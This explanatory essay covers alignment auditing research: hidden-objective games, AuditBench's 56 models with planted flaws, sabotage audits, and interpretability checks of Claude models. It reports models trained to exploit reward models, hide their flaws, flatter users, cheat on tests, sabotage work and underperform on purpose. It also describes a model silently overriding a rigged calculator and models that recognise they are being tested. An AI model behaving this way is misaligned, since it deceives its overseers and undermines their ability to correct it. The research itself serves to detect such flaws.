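*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes an auditing game in which four teams examined a language model without knowing what objective it had been given. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

The model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, was trained partly on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of mistakes made by reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 mistakes, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them. To win, an auditor had to go beyond individual behaviors, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and discover their common cause, which was that the model does whatever it predicts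 a reward model will score highly.

The teams' success does not show how much SAEs helped, because the training data also contained the answer. Later experiments separated the SAE's contribution from the data's by using AI agents as auditors, which can repeat the game many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data. Marks later acknowledged that searching the data by meaning, without an SAE, had been a good baseline in the original game.

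Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in English. They trained both the NLA and a new SAE on generic text, without the invented documents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the game. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data found the common cause in 12 to 15% of audits with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

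Most audits with an NLA therefore still failed. Repeating them would help. If audits succeed independently, the chance of at least one success in ten is

$$1 - (1 - 0.12)^{10} \approx 72\%$$

at a success rate of 12%, and about 26% at a rate of 3%. But a developer would also have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

Agents unexpectedly did better when they could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, than when they could search all the training data. An NLA improved their results with all the data but not with the pretraining text alone. They often searched the pretraining text for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. When they had all the data, they seemed to assume that the problem came from the later stages of training, and mostly searched there.

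SAEs did not reliably help in any of these conditions. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects them. NLAs described that idea, sometimes naming the Oxford study, but agents using them did not find significantly more of the habits.

Two design choices may have favoured the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer produced text about individual habits but not their common cause. An auditor of a new model would not know which layer to choose. They also changed the earlier study's grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the rules undervalued it.

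The NLA also started as a copy of the faulty model, as it would in a real audit. Its explanations could therefore partly reflect information about the invented study in its own weights instead of the activation, as with the Russian replies. One way to check would be to give the NLA activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku and count how often it still mentions reward models.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

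Because one model is a narrow basis for comparing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or criticising proposals to regulate AI. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from documents describing it. The team also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

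The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool. The table shows some of the overall success rates.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
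| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs. In each, a helper model writes many varied prompts, and the agent sees both the prompts and the replies. When a tool had no helper, the agent often neglected it. For example, one tool let the agent make the model continue plain text, but the agent never used it in two thirds of the audits where it was available.

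The five tools that use activations were SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. They helped most on models that had learned the planted flaw from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

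SAEs clearly helped with one model that criticised AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features for AI governance suggested what to ask about. But it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits with either of two output-only tools and in 14 with activation oracles. The model was one of 12 that the team had used to develop its tools, so these results may be somewhat inflated.

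In other cases, the agent did not follow up a useful clue from the SAE. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

No activation-based tool helped the auditing agent find the flaw in a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When a helper model prompted the audited model to write messages as a user, the audited model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the flaw in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had been trained.

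The comparison was not entirely even, because the SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the agent could tell the helper models which subjects to explore. A behaviour that appears only in certain situations might leave no trace in activations from generic prompts. Reading activations on the helper models' prompts would show whether activations reveal anything that the replies don't. AuditBench did not include NLAs, so it can't show how they compare with the three best tools.

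How the team planted the behaviours also affects the results. Having a model continue plain text worked especially well on models trained on documents (up to 86.6%), probably because this resembles their training. Activation-based tools may also have had an advantage, since narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's representations in a readable way. Natural flaws may be more spread out, in which case these tools could do worse on them than they did here.

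Sheshadri and colleagues cite two cases in which output-only methods fell short. In another game from 2025, seeing only outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. In the other case, an agent that compared activations from before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the fine-tuning data more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

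### Google DeepMind's results with sparse autoencoders

SAEs had already done poorly on a practical task at Google DeepMind, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE-based probes did worse than ordinary linear probes on test prompts that differed from the training data. Linear probes also need less compute. Because of this result and parallel work, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

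Marks replied that the experiment tests something else, because even if an SAE perfectly separated a model's concepts, a classifier that uses a few of its features might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. Another commenter argued that the comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage, because their features contain less information than the activations, and a probe trained on clean labels is close to the best possible tool for finding a concept people have already defined. This commenter proposed testing whether SAEs can predict a model's behaviour, such as refusing a request.

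One author replied that the decision did not depend on this experiment alone. Several other practical uses of SAEs had failed, including attempts to make models forget information. SAEs also miss some concepts, and their few successes seemed contrived or limited to suggesting hypotheses. The author would have accepted SAEs doing slightly worse than ordinary probes, but took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

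A test with planted features supports the complaint that SAEs miss concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four leading types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features in artificial data, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that make them up. How far this applies to language models is uncertain, because their true features are unknown.

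Marks agreed that simple baselines had weakened the case for SAEs. He cited the search in the auditing game, the ordinary probes that found the same spurious cues as SAEs, and the deletion of gendered words from the biographies. He wrote that when a method works as well without looking inside the model, the result counts against interpretability in general, not just SAEs.

He still saw a use for it. He estimated that only about 35% of its value comes from finding problems nobody expected. He thought most of the value comes from correcting a known problem when no available data separate the wrong behaviour from the right one, as SHIFT did with the biographies. Another participant doubted that this situation is common, since the effort spent on interpretability could instead go into collecting the missing examples.

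The planted-flaw tests measure whether auditors can find a problem, so they provide little evidence about the use that Marks values most, which is repairing a model without data that separate right from wrong behaviour. Testing that use would require giving two teams a model with a known flaw, withholding those data, and comparing their repairs.

### Audits before release

Anthropic's pre-release audits rely heavily on testing outputs. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of this process on five models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They had trained three of the models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and the other two were benign. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs had two hours to study the results.

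The researcher classified all five models correctly, which guessing would achieve about once in 32 attempts. Only one of the three saboteurs stood out in the agent's own reports and average scores. The agent had usually recognised sabotage in individual conversations, but the summaries obscured this for the other two saboteurs because even the benign models misbehaved fairly often. Reading activations would not have fixed this problem with the summaries. The saboteurs were not trained to hide their behaviour, so the test provides little evidence about less obvious flaws.

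Anthropic also used NLAs in its 2026 audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. One case involved the replies in the wrong language. In another, automatic tests of Opus 4.6's outputs had shown that it sometimes ignored its tools' results. The researchers gave it a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy.

The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator. They mentioned deception only at the answer itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. A graph of SAE features supported the first part of this account by showing that the model drew on the calculator's number when it answered, but more strongly on its own. Inspection changed how the researchers understood a problem that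 output tests had already found.

The audits also examined whether the models recognised that they were being tested, which could make their good behaviour in the tests less informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA explanations at 50 random tokens of each Opus 4.6 response and counted the response as test-aware if any explanation referred to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was test-aware on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It was also test-aware in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, though it never mentioned being tested in those. The rate in ordinary use of Claude's website was below 1%.

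These percentages depend on the counting rule. If each explanation has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of responses with 50 explanations will contain at least one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the results as relative, and checked that they changed in the right direction. Rewriting test prompts to sound more realistic and steering the activations away from the idea of a test both tended to lower the measured awareness.

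The measure, which is based on activations, can also miss suspicion that the model states in its text. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected this suspicion, because the 50 tokens covered only a small part of each long response.

Anthropic trained these models, built the NLAs and ran these checks itself. It has published the training code and NLAs for several open models, so outsiders can test the method on those models, but they can't repeat the audits of Claude without access to its activations.
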